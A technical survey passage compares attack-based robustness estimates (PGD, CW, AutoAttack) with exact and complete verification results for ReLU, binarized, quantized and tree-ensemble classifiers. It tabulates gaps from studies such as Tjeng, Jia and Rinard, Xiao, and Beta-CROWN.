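A plot of the loss around the image, in the two directions given by PGD's change and the verifier's change, showed adversarial examples in only a corner of the allowed region. PGD moves a fixed distance at each step, so unless the step size shrinks enough, it can bounce between the edges of the region without landing in the corner. The gradient over much of the region also pointed towards PGD's result and away from the corner.

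### How a network could be trained to look robust

Tjeng and colleagues point out that this weakness suggests a way to make a network look robust when it isn't. Suppose a network has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05 for each of 1,000 images, and the claim concerns ε = 0.1. PGD will probably find most of them. If further training moves them all out to 0.099, none of the images becomes robust at ε = 0.1, so the exact robust accuracy stays the same. But PGD will miss many more of the adversarial examples, so the accuracy under PGD rises.

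Tjeng and colleagues describe a training objective that would deliberately widen the gap between reported and exact robust accuracy by maximising the number of adversarial examples with a minimal distortion close to ε, but they didn't train a network this way. Ordinary adversarial training might have the same effect by accident, because it corrects only the adversarial examples that its own attack finds. The results for the fully connected network don't suggest that this happened on a large scale, since exact verification lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.71 percentage points.

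In this example, the distances would have grown from 0.05 to 0.099. A study of average distances, like the one by Carlini and colleagues in 2017, would correctly show an improvement, but the claim about ε = 0.1 would be false for all 1,000 images. Evaluators therefore need to check robustness at the defense's claimed ε as well as the average distance.

When a verifier is too slow, running the attack at slightly larger values of ε may give a warning. In the one-ReLU network whose nearest adversarial example is at 0.95, raising ε from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of successful random starts from 15% to about 27%. If a network's accuracy under attack drops steeply just above the claimed ε, many of its nearest adversarial examples may lie just inside or outside that limit. An image with an adversarial example at the larger ε is worth passing to the verifier, although that example does not refute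 the claim at the smaller ε.

### Attacks that measure distance

CW makes similar errors on individual images. Croce and colleagues could compare it with exact L2 distances because a ReLU network is linear within any region of the input space where no ReLU switches on or off. Within such a region, a formula gives the distance from the image to the decision boundary. If the boundary is closer than the edge of the region, no other region can contain a closer adversarial example, so that distance is the exact minimal distortion.

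This condition rarely holds on ordinarily trained networks, whose regions are small. Croce and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that enlarges the regions and moves the decision boundary away from the images. On a fully connected traffic-sign network trained this way, they found the exact distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images.

CW did well on most images, but its distance was at least 10% too large on 2,330 images and at least 20% too large on 1,145. The largest error was 235%. On each of these images, CW fails to find an existing adversarial example for every ε between the exact distance and its own. Computing the exact distances, along with lower bounds for the remaining images, took 1,701 seconds, while CW took 16,327.

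The penalty is meant to make robustness provable, so this is another result from outside the empirical defenses. It adds to the evidence that an attack's estimates can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong on a substantial minority of images.

### What stronger attacks changed

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to make evaluations more reliable. It combines four attacks:

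- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the standard training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, which doesn't change when the network's scores are all multiplied by a constant.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

An image counts towards the attack accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network and dataset, so an evaluator can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size. Croce and Hein report that some of the four attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but that at least one always worked well in their tests.

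Some accuracies measured with PGD fell much further under AutoAttack than any of the PGD figures above fell under exact verification. On Feature Scatter, one of the gradient-masking defenses that Gomes tested, AutoAttack accuracy was 28.5 points below PGD accuracy. That is almost three times the largest gap that Tjeng and colleagues found between PGD and exact accuracy. None of the defenses in their table is known to mask its gradients, so the table probably understates how much PGD can overestimate the robustness of defenses that do.

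Other attacks are still needed alongside AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure can be lower because another attack may have fooled the model on images where AutoAttack failed.

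When certified-training papers report both AutoAttack accuracy and verified accuracy, the difference between them is an upper limit on the share of images whose adversarial examples AutoAttack missed, because it also includes images on which the verifier timed out. To measure AutoAttack's misses on an adversarially trained network, an evaluator would have to report counterexamples and timeouts separately.

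## Do claims for binarized, quantized and tree-based models survive exact checks?

The exact checks so far covered ReLU networks, whose gradients usually give an attacker a useful direction. Binarized networks, networks with coarsely rounded weights and ensembles of decision trees instead compute step functions of the input. Their output stays constant while a pixel changes a little and then jumps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient masking is therefore built into these models, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness and an exact check matters more than it does for a ReLU network.

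### The claim that binarized networks resist attack

In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by these weights, adds them up, then shifts and rescales the sum. It outputs +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Such networks need little memory and computation, so they are attractive for phones and embedded devices.

Training a binarized network needs a gradient, so researchers replace the sign function with a smoother one when computing it. Attackers use the same substitute, which may poorly reflect how the real network behaves. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) varied one input value of a small binarized network with three hidden layers of 30 units and found that the real outputs behaved very differently from those of the smoothed version.

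*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) claimed that binarized networks are more robust than ordinary ones against some attacks and about equally robust in the worst case. The table shows the accuracy of the paper's largest MNIST networks, without adversarial training, when each pixel may change by up to 0.3. In the last column, the attacker computed the altered images on a separate ReLU network that imitated the target.

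| Network | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM images from the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with a scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The binarized network looks far more robust than the ordinary one under a direct attack, but less robust under the transferred attack. An attacker with full access to the binarized network did worse than one without access, which is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed.

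Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking in their plain binarized networks. These networks produced very large inputs to the softmax, about four times as large as usual in one network, which flattens the gradient much as defensive distillation does. A small learned scaling factor in the hidden layers corrected this, and accuracy under FGSM dropped from 78% to 16%. They also suspected that jumps in the network's output make its gradients a poor guide for attacks, which scaling can't correct.

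The CW attack reduced nearly all the ordinary networks to zero accuracy after 100 iterations, but the largest plain binarized network kept 22%. A version that chose some of its weights at random on every run kept 71%. Its accuracy fell to 38% after 1,000 iterations, so the 71% was partly due to the attack's short run.

### How the check becomes a Boolean formula

The property that defeats gradients also makes a binarized network easy to write as logic. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each +1 or −1. An input agrees with its weight if both have the same sign, and it then adds +1 to the sum. Otherwise it adds −1. The sum is a whole number, so a threshold such as −1.27 has the same effect as −1. A unit with threshold C therefore outputs +1 exactly when:

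number of agreeing inputs ≥ (n + C) / 2

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a unit with two inputs, x₁ with weight +1 and x₂ with weight −1. After the shift and rescaling, the unit outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27. C is then −1, so the number of inputs that match the sign of their weight must be at least one half, and therefore at least one. The unit reduces to the statement "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1".

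Narodytska and colleagues translate every unit into true-or-false constraints of this kind, then add constraints for the allowed pixel changes and for a wrong label. A SAT solver checks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the constraints. If so, the assignment gives an adversarial example; otherwise the image is robust. An encoding with whole-number variables is also exact but solved up to 30% fewer problems in their tests.

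They also sped up the search by splitting the network after its first block of layers. The solver proposes an output of the first block that some allowed image can produce, then checks whether the remaining layers turn it into a wrong label. If they don't, the solver finds which parts of that output kept the label correct and rules out every other output that shares them.

The Boolean constraints for a binarized network depend only on its weights, so an evaluator can compute them once and reuse them for every image. A MILP for a ReLU network needs bounds on each unit, and these bounds depend on the image.

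A purely Boolean encoding does not cover networks that keep some ordinary layers, such as those of Galloway and colleagues. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou to handle networks with both binarized and ordinary components. More recent work, such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), aims to produce certified answers.

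### Undefended binarized networks

Narodytska and colleagues ran their check on MNIST digits placed on photographic backgrounds. The network classified 70% of the unaltered images correctly. The researchers checked 200 of the correctly classified images, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The table shows the results of the split search.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Timed out |
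|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 grey levels | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 grey levels | 4 | 112 | 84 |

At least 56% of the images have an adversarial example with a change of 5 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.02. Binarization didn't make this network robust. But the backgrounds make the task harder than ordinary MNIST, so the result doesn't directly refute the figures of Galloway and colleagues.

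Khalil and colleagues used an exact solver to judge a gradient attack, iterated FGSM, on binarized networks. They wrote the network as a MILP and maximised the score of one wrong class minus the score of the predicted class. On small networks, the solver found the best possible attack, and iterated FGSM often fell far short of it. The solver soon became too slow as the networks grew. With ε = 0.01, it took 27 seconds per image on average for two hidden layers of 100 units and 777 seconds for two layers of 200 units.

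IProp, an attack designed for larger networks, works backwards from the last hidden layer. It picks values for that layer that favour the wrong class, searches for values in the previous layer that would produce them, and continues until it reaches the pixels. IProp beat FGSM on nearly all the networks tested. But IProp can miss adversarial examples, and the MILP results cover only the class with the second-highest score, so neither gives the exact robust accuracy.

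### PGD accuracy beside exact robust accuracy

The clearest comparison comes from *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020). They trained binarized convolutional networks with an adapted form of PGD adversarial training, then ran both 100-step PGD and an exact verifier on the test images. The table covers their larger architecture, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

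| Data | ε in training | ε in the test | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 3.79 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 92.56% | 75.35% | 17.21 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 46.84 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.1 | 94.82% | 93.71% | 1.11 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% | 10.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 38.22% | 30.49% | 7.73 |
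| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 19.60% | 4.98% | 14.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 |

The verifier settled every image except in the third row, where 0.01% timed out, so the gaps consist almost entirely of adversarial examples that the attack missed. In the third row, the network classified 97.46% of the unaltered images correctly, but 57.32% of all images were correctly classified and breakable. PGD found adversarial examples for 10.48% of all images and missed 46.84%, about four out of five of the breakable ones. The worst figure that Tjeng and colleagues found on ReLU networks was 43%.

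That network wasn't trained to withstand changes of 0.3, so the 47-point gap doesn't refute a claim of robustness under the threat model it was trained for. At the training ε, the gaps ranged from 3.8 to 14.3 points across Jia and Rinard's two architectures. The misses that Tjeng and colleagues confirmed came to less than one point on each of their two adversarially trained ReLU networks.

PGD accuracy was also unreliable for comparing the two MNIST networks. At a test ε of 0.3, they scored 86.98% and 87.90% under PGD, but their exact robust accuracies were 40.14% and 77.59%. At a test ε of 0.1, the network trained at 0.1 had the higher PGD accuracy, but the one trained at 0.3 had the higher exact robust accuracy.

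The choice of substitute gradient explains part of the problem. The usual substitute passes a gradient through a unit only if the unit's sum lies between −1 and 1, and blocks it otherwise. Jia and Rinard compared this with the gradient of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that never blocks the signal completely. They also tried an adaptive version, whose steepness they set so that PGD succeeded as often as possible. These are the results for the larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

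| Gradient in training and attack | PGD accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual substitute | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| tanh | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive, with examples from the verifier | 26.41% | 22.55% |

Exact robust accuracy nearly doubled from the first row to the third, but PGD accuracy rose by only two points. Better gradients improved both the training and the attack, and these effects largely cancelled out in PGD accuracy. For the last row, Jia and Rinard also used the verifier in training. When PGD failed to find an adversarial example for a training image during the last ten passes over the data, the verifier supplied one.

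These results don't show that binarization is the only cause of the gaps. Jia and Rinard quote results for ReLU networks with the same architectures, which another group had trained to be easy to verify. The smaller MNIST ReLU network had 92.05% PGD accuracy at ε = 0.3 and 80.68% verified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on 1.02% of the images. PGD therefore overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 10 points, compared with 14 for the binarized version.

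The comparison also tests the claim that binarized networks are at least as robust as ordinary ones. In six of the eight pairs, the binarized network's exact robust accuracy was lower than the ReLU network's verified accuracy, which is only a lower bound on its robust accuracy. For the smaller CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, for example, the binarized network's figure was 26.13% and the ReLU network's was 45.93%. In the other two pairs, too many checks of the ReLU network timed out to tell which network was more robust. Jia and Rinard trained each network once and used different methods from the other group, so binarization may not account for the whole difference.

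### The price of complete answers

Jia and Rinard's verifier took a fraction of a second per image because they changed both the solver and the networks. Their solver works directly with constraints on the number of agreeing inputs. If a unit must output −1 and one more agreement would switch it to +1, all its undecided inputs must disagree, so the solver sets them at once.

They also set many weights to zero and added a training penalty that lowers the number of agreements at which a unit switches. With sparse weights but without the penalty, verifying the larger MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 took an average of 2,443 seconds per image, and 65% of 40 sampled images timed out after an hour. The penalty cut the average to 0.005 seconds, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%. An evaluator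 can't make these changes to a finished binarized network, because the result would be a different network from the one in the claim.

For MNIST, the network also first rounds each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which makes small changes to many pixels harmless. The attacker can affect only pixels close enough to the boundary between two levels. A black pixel, for example, has the value 0 and still rounds to 0 after rising by 0.3. This robustness is real, because rounding is part of the deployed network, and the verifier takes it into account.

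Fast verification can check defenses that are awkward to attack. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks into a defense that rejects any image on which the networks disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both give the same wrong answer. The exact percentages of images on which an attack could succeed at ε = 0.3 were 33.58% for the smaller network alone, 22.41% for the larger one and 17.21% for the pair.

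### Counting adversarial inputs

A complete verifier reports whether an image has an adversarial example, but not how many. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, estimate the number for binarized networks with a tool called NPAQ. It works as follows:

1. Write the network, the allowed changes and the condition "the label changes" as one Boolean formula.
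2. Use random hash functions to divide the inputs that satisfy the formula into many buckets of roughly equal size.
3. Let a SAT solver list the inputs in one bucket.
4. Multiply their number by the number of buckets.

The formula contains helper variables as well as pixels, so one adversarial input may satisfy it with several settings of the helpers. NPAQ counts only distinct settings of the pixels, so it counts each such input once.

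The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate r and the true count N satisfy:

N / (1 + t) ≤ r ≤ (1 + t) · N

Exact counting is at least as hard as deciding whether an adversarial input exists, and probably much harder, so Baluta and colleagues estimated the counts instead. They used a tolerance t of 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so an estimate of 900 means, with 80% confidence, that the true count lies between 500 and 1,620.

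Baluta and colleagues used the tool to test an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks may be more robust than adversarially trained ones. The FGSM results of Galloway and colleagues follow this pattern. Baluta and colleagues shrank MNIST images to 10 × 10 black or white pixels and let the attacker flip up to two. They retrained four networks on FGSM examples, generated either once before retraining or afresh during it, and averaged the count over 30 test images.

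| Hidden layers | Undefended | Examples made before, 1 pass | Before, 5 passes | Examples made during, 1 pass | During, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The undefended network had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and Baluta and colleagues conclude that the counts confirm the earlier suggestion for these networks. The error guarantee doesn't support this conclusion, because each estimate may be off by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction. Two estimates are therefore certain to be in the right order only if they differ by a factor of more than 3.24 (1.8²). The estimates for an undefended network and any of its retrained versions differ by a factor of at most 1.86 (961 to 518).

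The real errors may be much smaller, since the counts changed by about 10% at most when Baluta and colleagues tightened the tolerance on three other formulas. The differences in the table may therefore be real, although a result of 11 or more out of 16 would also occur about 10% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss.

Brute force would have given a better answer in this experiment. With 100 pixels and at most two flips, each image has only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 allowed versions, and running the small networks on all of them would have given exact counts. Estimation is more useful when the attacker may flip five pixels, which allows about 75 million versions, but in that setting the tool timed out on 17 of the 30 images for the largest network.

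A low count of adversarial inputs also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. Suppose one network has a single adversarial input around each of 30 images, and another has 1,000 around one image and none around the other 29. The first has far fewer adversarial inputs, but an attacker who finds them all can make it misclassify every image. The count does give the probability that a random change causes a mistake, and it can suggest how easily an attack that relies on random starts will succeed.

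### Networks with several bits per weight

A quantized network stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, often more than one. Its robustness does not necessarily rise or fall steadily as the number of bits increases.

Take a network with one pixel x, which is black (0) in the unaltered image and which the attacker may raise to 1. The margin of the correct class is 0.72 − w · x, where the weight w is 0.70 before rounding. The smallest margin is at x = 1, so the network is robust when w is below 0.72. Rounding w to different numbers of binary digits after the point gives:

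| Binary digits | Rounded weight | Smallest margin | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.03 | no |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.0325 | yes |
| No rounding | 0.70 | 0.02 | yes |

Robustness disappears when the network is rounded to two digits and returns at four. A proof for the original network therefore doesn't establish whether its rounded version is robust, even though both classify the unaltered image correctly. The evaluator has to check the network that will run, with its own rounding.

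Narodytska and colleagues expect that their Boolean encoding could in principle handle weights with a fixed number of bits, but that scaling it would be even harder than for binarized networks. None of the exact robustness results above covers a network with several bits per weight, so they neither support nor refute claims that such quantization is a defense.

### Tree ensembles

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether one pixel is brighter than 0.3, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score or a class. An ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, the trees are trained separately, while in a boosted model they are added one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. Like a binarized network, an ensemble changes its output only when an input crosses a threshold.

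An exact check represents each test with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Suppose an ensemble has two trees, and the classification is correct while the sum of their scores is positive. One tree gives 2 if pixel x₁ is at most 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The other gives 1.5 if pixel x₂ is above 0.6 and −1 otherwise. In the original image, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9. Let a be 1 if x₁ rises above 0.3, and b be 1 if x₂ falls to 0.6 or below. The total score is then:

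3.5 − 3a − 2.5b

Crossing only one threshold leaves a score of 0.5 or 1, so the classification stays correct, but crossing both gives −2. The nearest adversarial example must therefore lower x₂ by 0.3 and raise x₁ by slightly more than 0.1, so the minimal L-infinity distortion is 0.3. An attack that tries one pixel at a time would find no adversarial example. Deeper trees need extra variables to mark which leaf the input reaches, but the problem remains a MILP.

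Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used a MILP solver to find the nearest input that changes an ensemble's prediction. They also designed a faster method that is not guaranteed to find the nearest one. On a digit recognition task, both random forests and boosted trees were extremely easy to fool.

They then hardened a boosted model by adding adversarial examples to the training set in each boosting round, and reported that it lost no predictive accuracy. The MILP solver can test this form of adversarial training as Reluplex tested PGD training, by measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example before and after hardening.

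In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) grow each tree by minimising a loss that accounts for a formal threat model at every step. They report that the resulting ensembles were accurate and nearly insensitive to attack on three public datasets. A solver that covers every combination of thresholds within the threat model could check that result exactly.

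## What can be checked on larger adversarially trained networks?

Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 test images was robust on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs. On two other adversarially trained MNIST networks, Croce and colleagues could prove at most 1% of the images robust. Network size explains some of this difference, but the training method often matters more.

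### Unstable ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues recorded what their MILP verifier faced on five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. All figures are averages per image.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong classes ruled out in advance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 s |
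| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, certified with another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long to verify. It had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, each of which may force the solver to try two cases. The solver also had about six wrong classes left to consider, compared with two or three on the certified network. The large certified network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small adversarially trained one but took a third of the time.

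The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain verification time. The network that was slowest to verify had only 298 of them, but they made up 60% of its ReLUs, and the solver couldn't rule out any classes in advance.

Certified training minimises a bound on the loss. Unstable ReLUs loosen that bound, so training tends to make them stable, often by switching them off. On average, 3,130 ReLUs in the small certified network were provably off around each image, compared with 875 in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training computes the loss only at the points its attack finds. A ReLU that switches elsewhere in the allowed set adds nothing to that loss, but the verifier must still account for both of its states.

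Compared with no defense at all, however, adversarial training made small networks easier to verify in the 2017 study by Carlini and colleagues.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, offer a reason why adversarial training might help. In a linear network, changing every pixel by at most ε changes a score by at most:

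ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Training against the worst change therefore favours a small sum of the absolute values of the weights w. An L1 penalty, which adds this sum to the training loss, also favours a small sum and is known to drive many weights to zero. A solver needs less computation when many weights are zero. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar trend in nonlinear networks, but they did not test the idea on the networks from 2017.

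The effect is too weak to make larger networks tractable to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained the small convolutional architecture with PGD alone and gave the MILP verifier an hour for each of 100 images. It proved 19 robust and timed out on 77.

### Changing the defense to suit the verifier

Xiao and colleagues then made the network itself easier to verify, in four steps:

1. Add an L1 penalty to adversarial training.
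2. Set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.
3. Remove ReLUs that rarely switch. A ReLU that is on for fewer than 10% of the training images becomes a constant zero, and one that is off for fewer than 10% passes its input on unchanged.
4. Add a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the training loss.

The penalty for a ReLU whose input lies between l and u is:

−tanh(1 + u · l)

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and the penalty is close to −1. For example, the penalty is −0.995 when l = 1 and u = 2. It is 0 when l = −1 and u = 1, and 0.995 when l = −2 and u = 2.

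The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, because linear programs would be too slow during training. Xiao and colleagues tightened these bounds by cancelling terms that always-active units share. For example, if two such units compute 2 + x and 2 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic places their sum between 3 and 5, although it is always 4.

The table shows the effect on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Each row adds one step to the row above.

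| Training | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| L1 penalty | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| Small weights removed | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Stability penalty | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The verified figure in the first row covers 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. PGD accuracy barely changes from row to row, so almost all of the rise in verified accuracy comes from easier verification. The L1 penalty alone removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues also used such a penalty on their adversarially trained network, which took 135.74 seconds per image to verify. Without the penalty, verification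 would take longer.

The next table compares networks that use only the first three steps ("without") with networks that use all four ("with"). "Undecided" is an upper bound on the share of images that neither PGD nor the verifier settled.

| Data and ε | PGD accuracy, without | Verified, without | Undecided, without | PGD accuracy, with | Verified, with | Undecided, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
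| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 86.45% | 4.26% | 93.14% | 89.79% | 0.19% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.64% | 77.99% | 5.84% | 92.05% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.58% | 45.53% | 4.70% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.28% | 7.09% | 24.19% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 2.47% |

The stability penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. The rest of the gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, these account for at least 7.8 percentage points without the penalty and 10.3 with it, although PGD used only 40 steps and a stronger attack might have found some of them.

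Larger networks remained difficult to verify even with the penalty. An architecture with four convolutional layers raised PGD accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 93.25%, but the verifier proved only 59.6% of the first 1,000 images robust.

These proofs cover only the modified networks, so they don't test the original defense. They apply to what users get if a developer deploys one of these networks, but not to a published network that someone else trained.

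Exact results for the modified networks still give some evidence about the training method. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the modified networks have almost the same accuracy as the original on unaltered images and under PGD, so it would be surprising if the original were far less robust. This argument fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the stability penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 50.69% to 40.45% and PGD accuracy by 4.5 points. Exact robust accuracy is between 20.27% and 22.74% with the penalty and between 7.09% and 31.28% without it, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

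### Better bounds and faster branching

The alternative is to improve the verifier without changing the defended network. Most recent progress has come from verifiers that use branch and bound, as MILP solvers do, but with bounds that a GPU can compute quickly for many branches at once.

A method called CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. The upper one is the top edge of the triangle in the relaxed MILP, and the lower one is α · z, where z is the ReLU's input and α can be any number between 0 and 1. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The result is a linear function a · x + c that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value when every pixel may change by ε is:

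a · x₀ + c − ε · (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

x₀ is the unaltered image. If this bound is positive, the image is robust. Otherwise the verifier splits an unstable ReLU and computes a new bound for each case.

CROWN by itself doesn't use the information that a split provides. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units both compute max(x, 0). The margin is 0.3 plus twice the output of one unit minus the output of the other, so it is never below 0.3. Before any split, the best bound CROWN can give is −0.2, which is too low to prove robustness. In the branch where both units are on, the margin equals 0.3 + x. CROWN minimizes this over the whole range of x and gets −0.7 at x = −1, even though that input is outside the branch, because both units are off there. No unstable ReLUs remain, so the verifier can't improve the bound by splitting again.

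*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by subtracting β · x, with β ≥ 0. In this branch x is never negative, so the subtraction cannot raise the value and the bound stays valid. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.3 + x − x = 0.3, which proves this branch. The other three branches also give 0.3. In a real network, each split gets its own β, and the verifier tunes all the α and β values with a few steps of gradient ascent. Any allowed values give a valid bound, so it can stop tuning at any time.

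On a CIFAR-10 benchmark of 100 problems, with a limit of one hour each, Beta-CROWN took an average of 118 seconds per problem, while a verifier that solved linear programs took 2,368. Beta-CROWN timed out on 3% of the problems and the other verifier on 36%. Beta-CROWN also examined about 208,000 branches per problem, compared with about 1,000 for the other verifier.

Branch and bound can also handle networks without ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method needs only a suitable way to compute bounds, whereas Reluplex and the MILP encoding need a piecewise linear network.

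*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that splitting is less effective in larger networks, or networks not trained to be verifiable, because each split settles only a small part of the problem while many other ReLUs are still unstable. Loose bounds make this worse, so the paper adds constraints that cover several ReLUs together to give each branch a tighter starting bound.

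### Seven networks, 2020 to 2025

Progress is easiest to follow on a set of networks that several groups have checked. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, used two convolutional architectures, CNN-A with roughly 200,000 parameters and 10,000 units, and CNN-B with 2 million parameters and 20,000 units. They trained the networks adversarially, in some cases mixing in ordinary training, and added nothing to make verification easier.

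Their verifier, SDP-FO, describes each ReLU with products instead of a triangle. For an input z and output y, it requires:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y · (y − z) ≤ 0

These conditions hold only if y is the larger of 0 and z, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The verifier then relaxes the products in a way that links units to each other, which gives much tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. A standard solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 units, so Dathathri and colleagues rewrote the problem to make memory grow linearly with the number of units.

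On the MNIST version of CNN-A at ε = 0.1, a linear-programming verifier proved 0.4% of the images robust and SDP-FO proved 87.8%. Accuracy under PGD was 95.2%. Both verifiers checked the same network, so the low result from linear programming was almost entirely due to the verifier. SDP-FO took up to three hours on a graphics processor for a single check, and it doesn't branch, so more time can't settle every image. Dathathri and colleagues found that its bounds were looser on the larger CNN-B.

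Wang and colleagues later ran their verifier on the same networks, using 200 images and a PGD attack with 200 steps. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) then introduced BICCOS, a verifier that derives extra linear constraints from its branching. The table shows verified accuracies for ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Suffixes in the network names distinguish ways of training the same architecture. The last two columns give PGD accuracy minus verified accuracy.

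| Network | PGD accuracy | SDP-FO, 2020 | Beta-CROWN, 2021 | BICCOS, 2025 | Remainder, 2021 | Remainder, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 39.6% | 44.0% | 49.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 48.5% | 11.5 | 4.5 |
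| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 9.5 | 1.5 |

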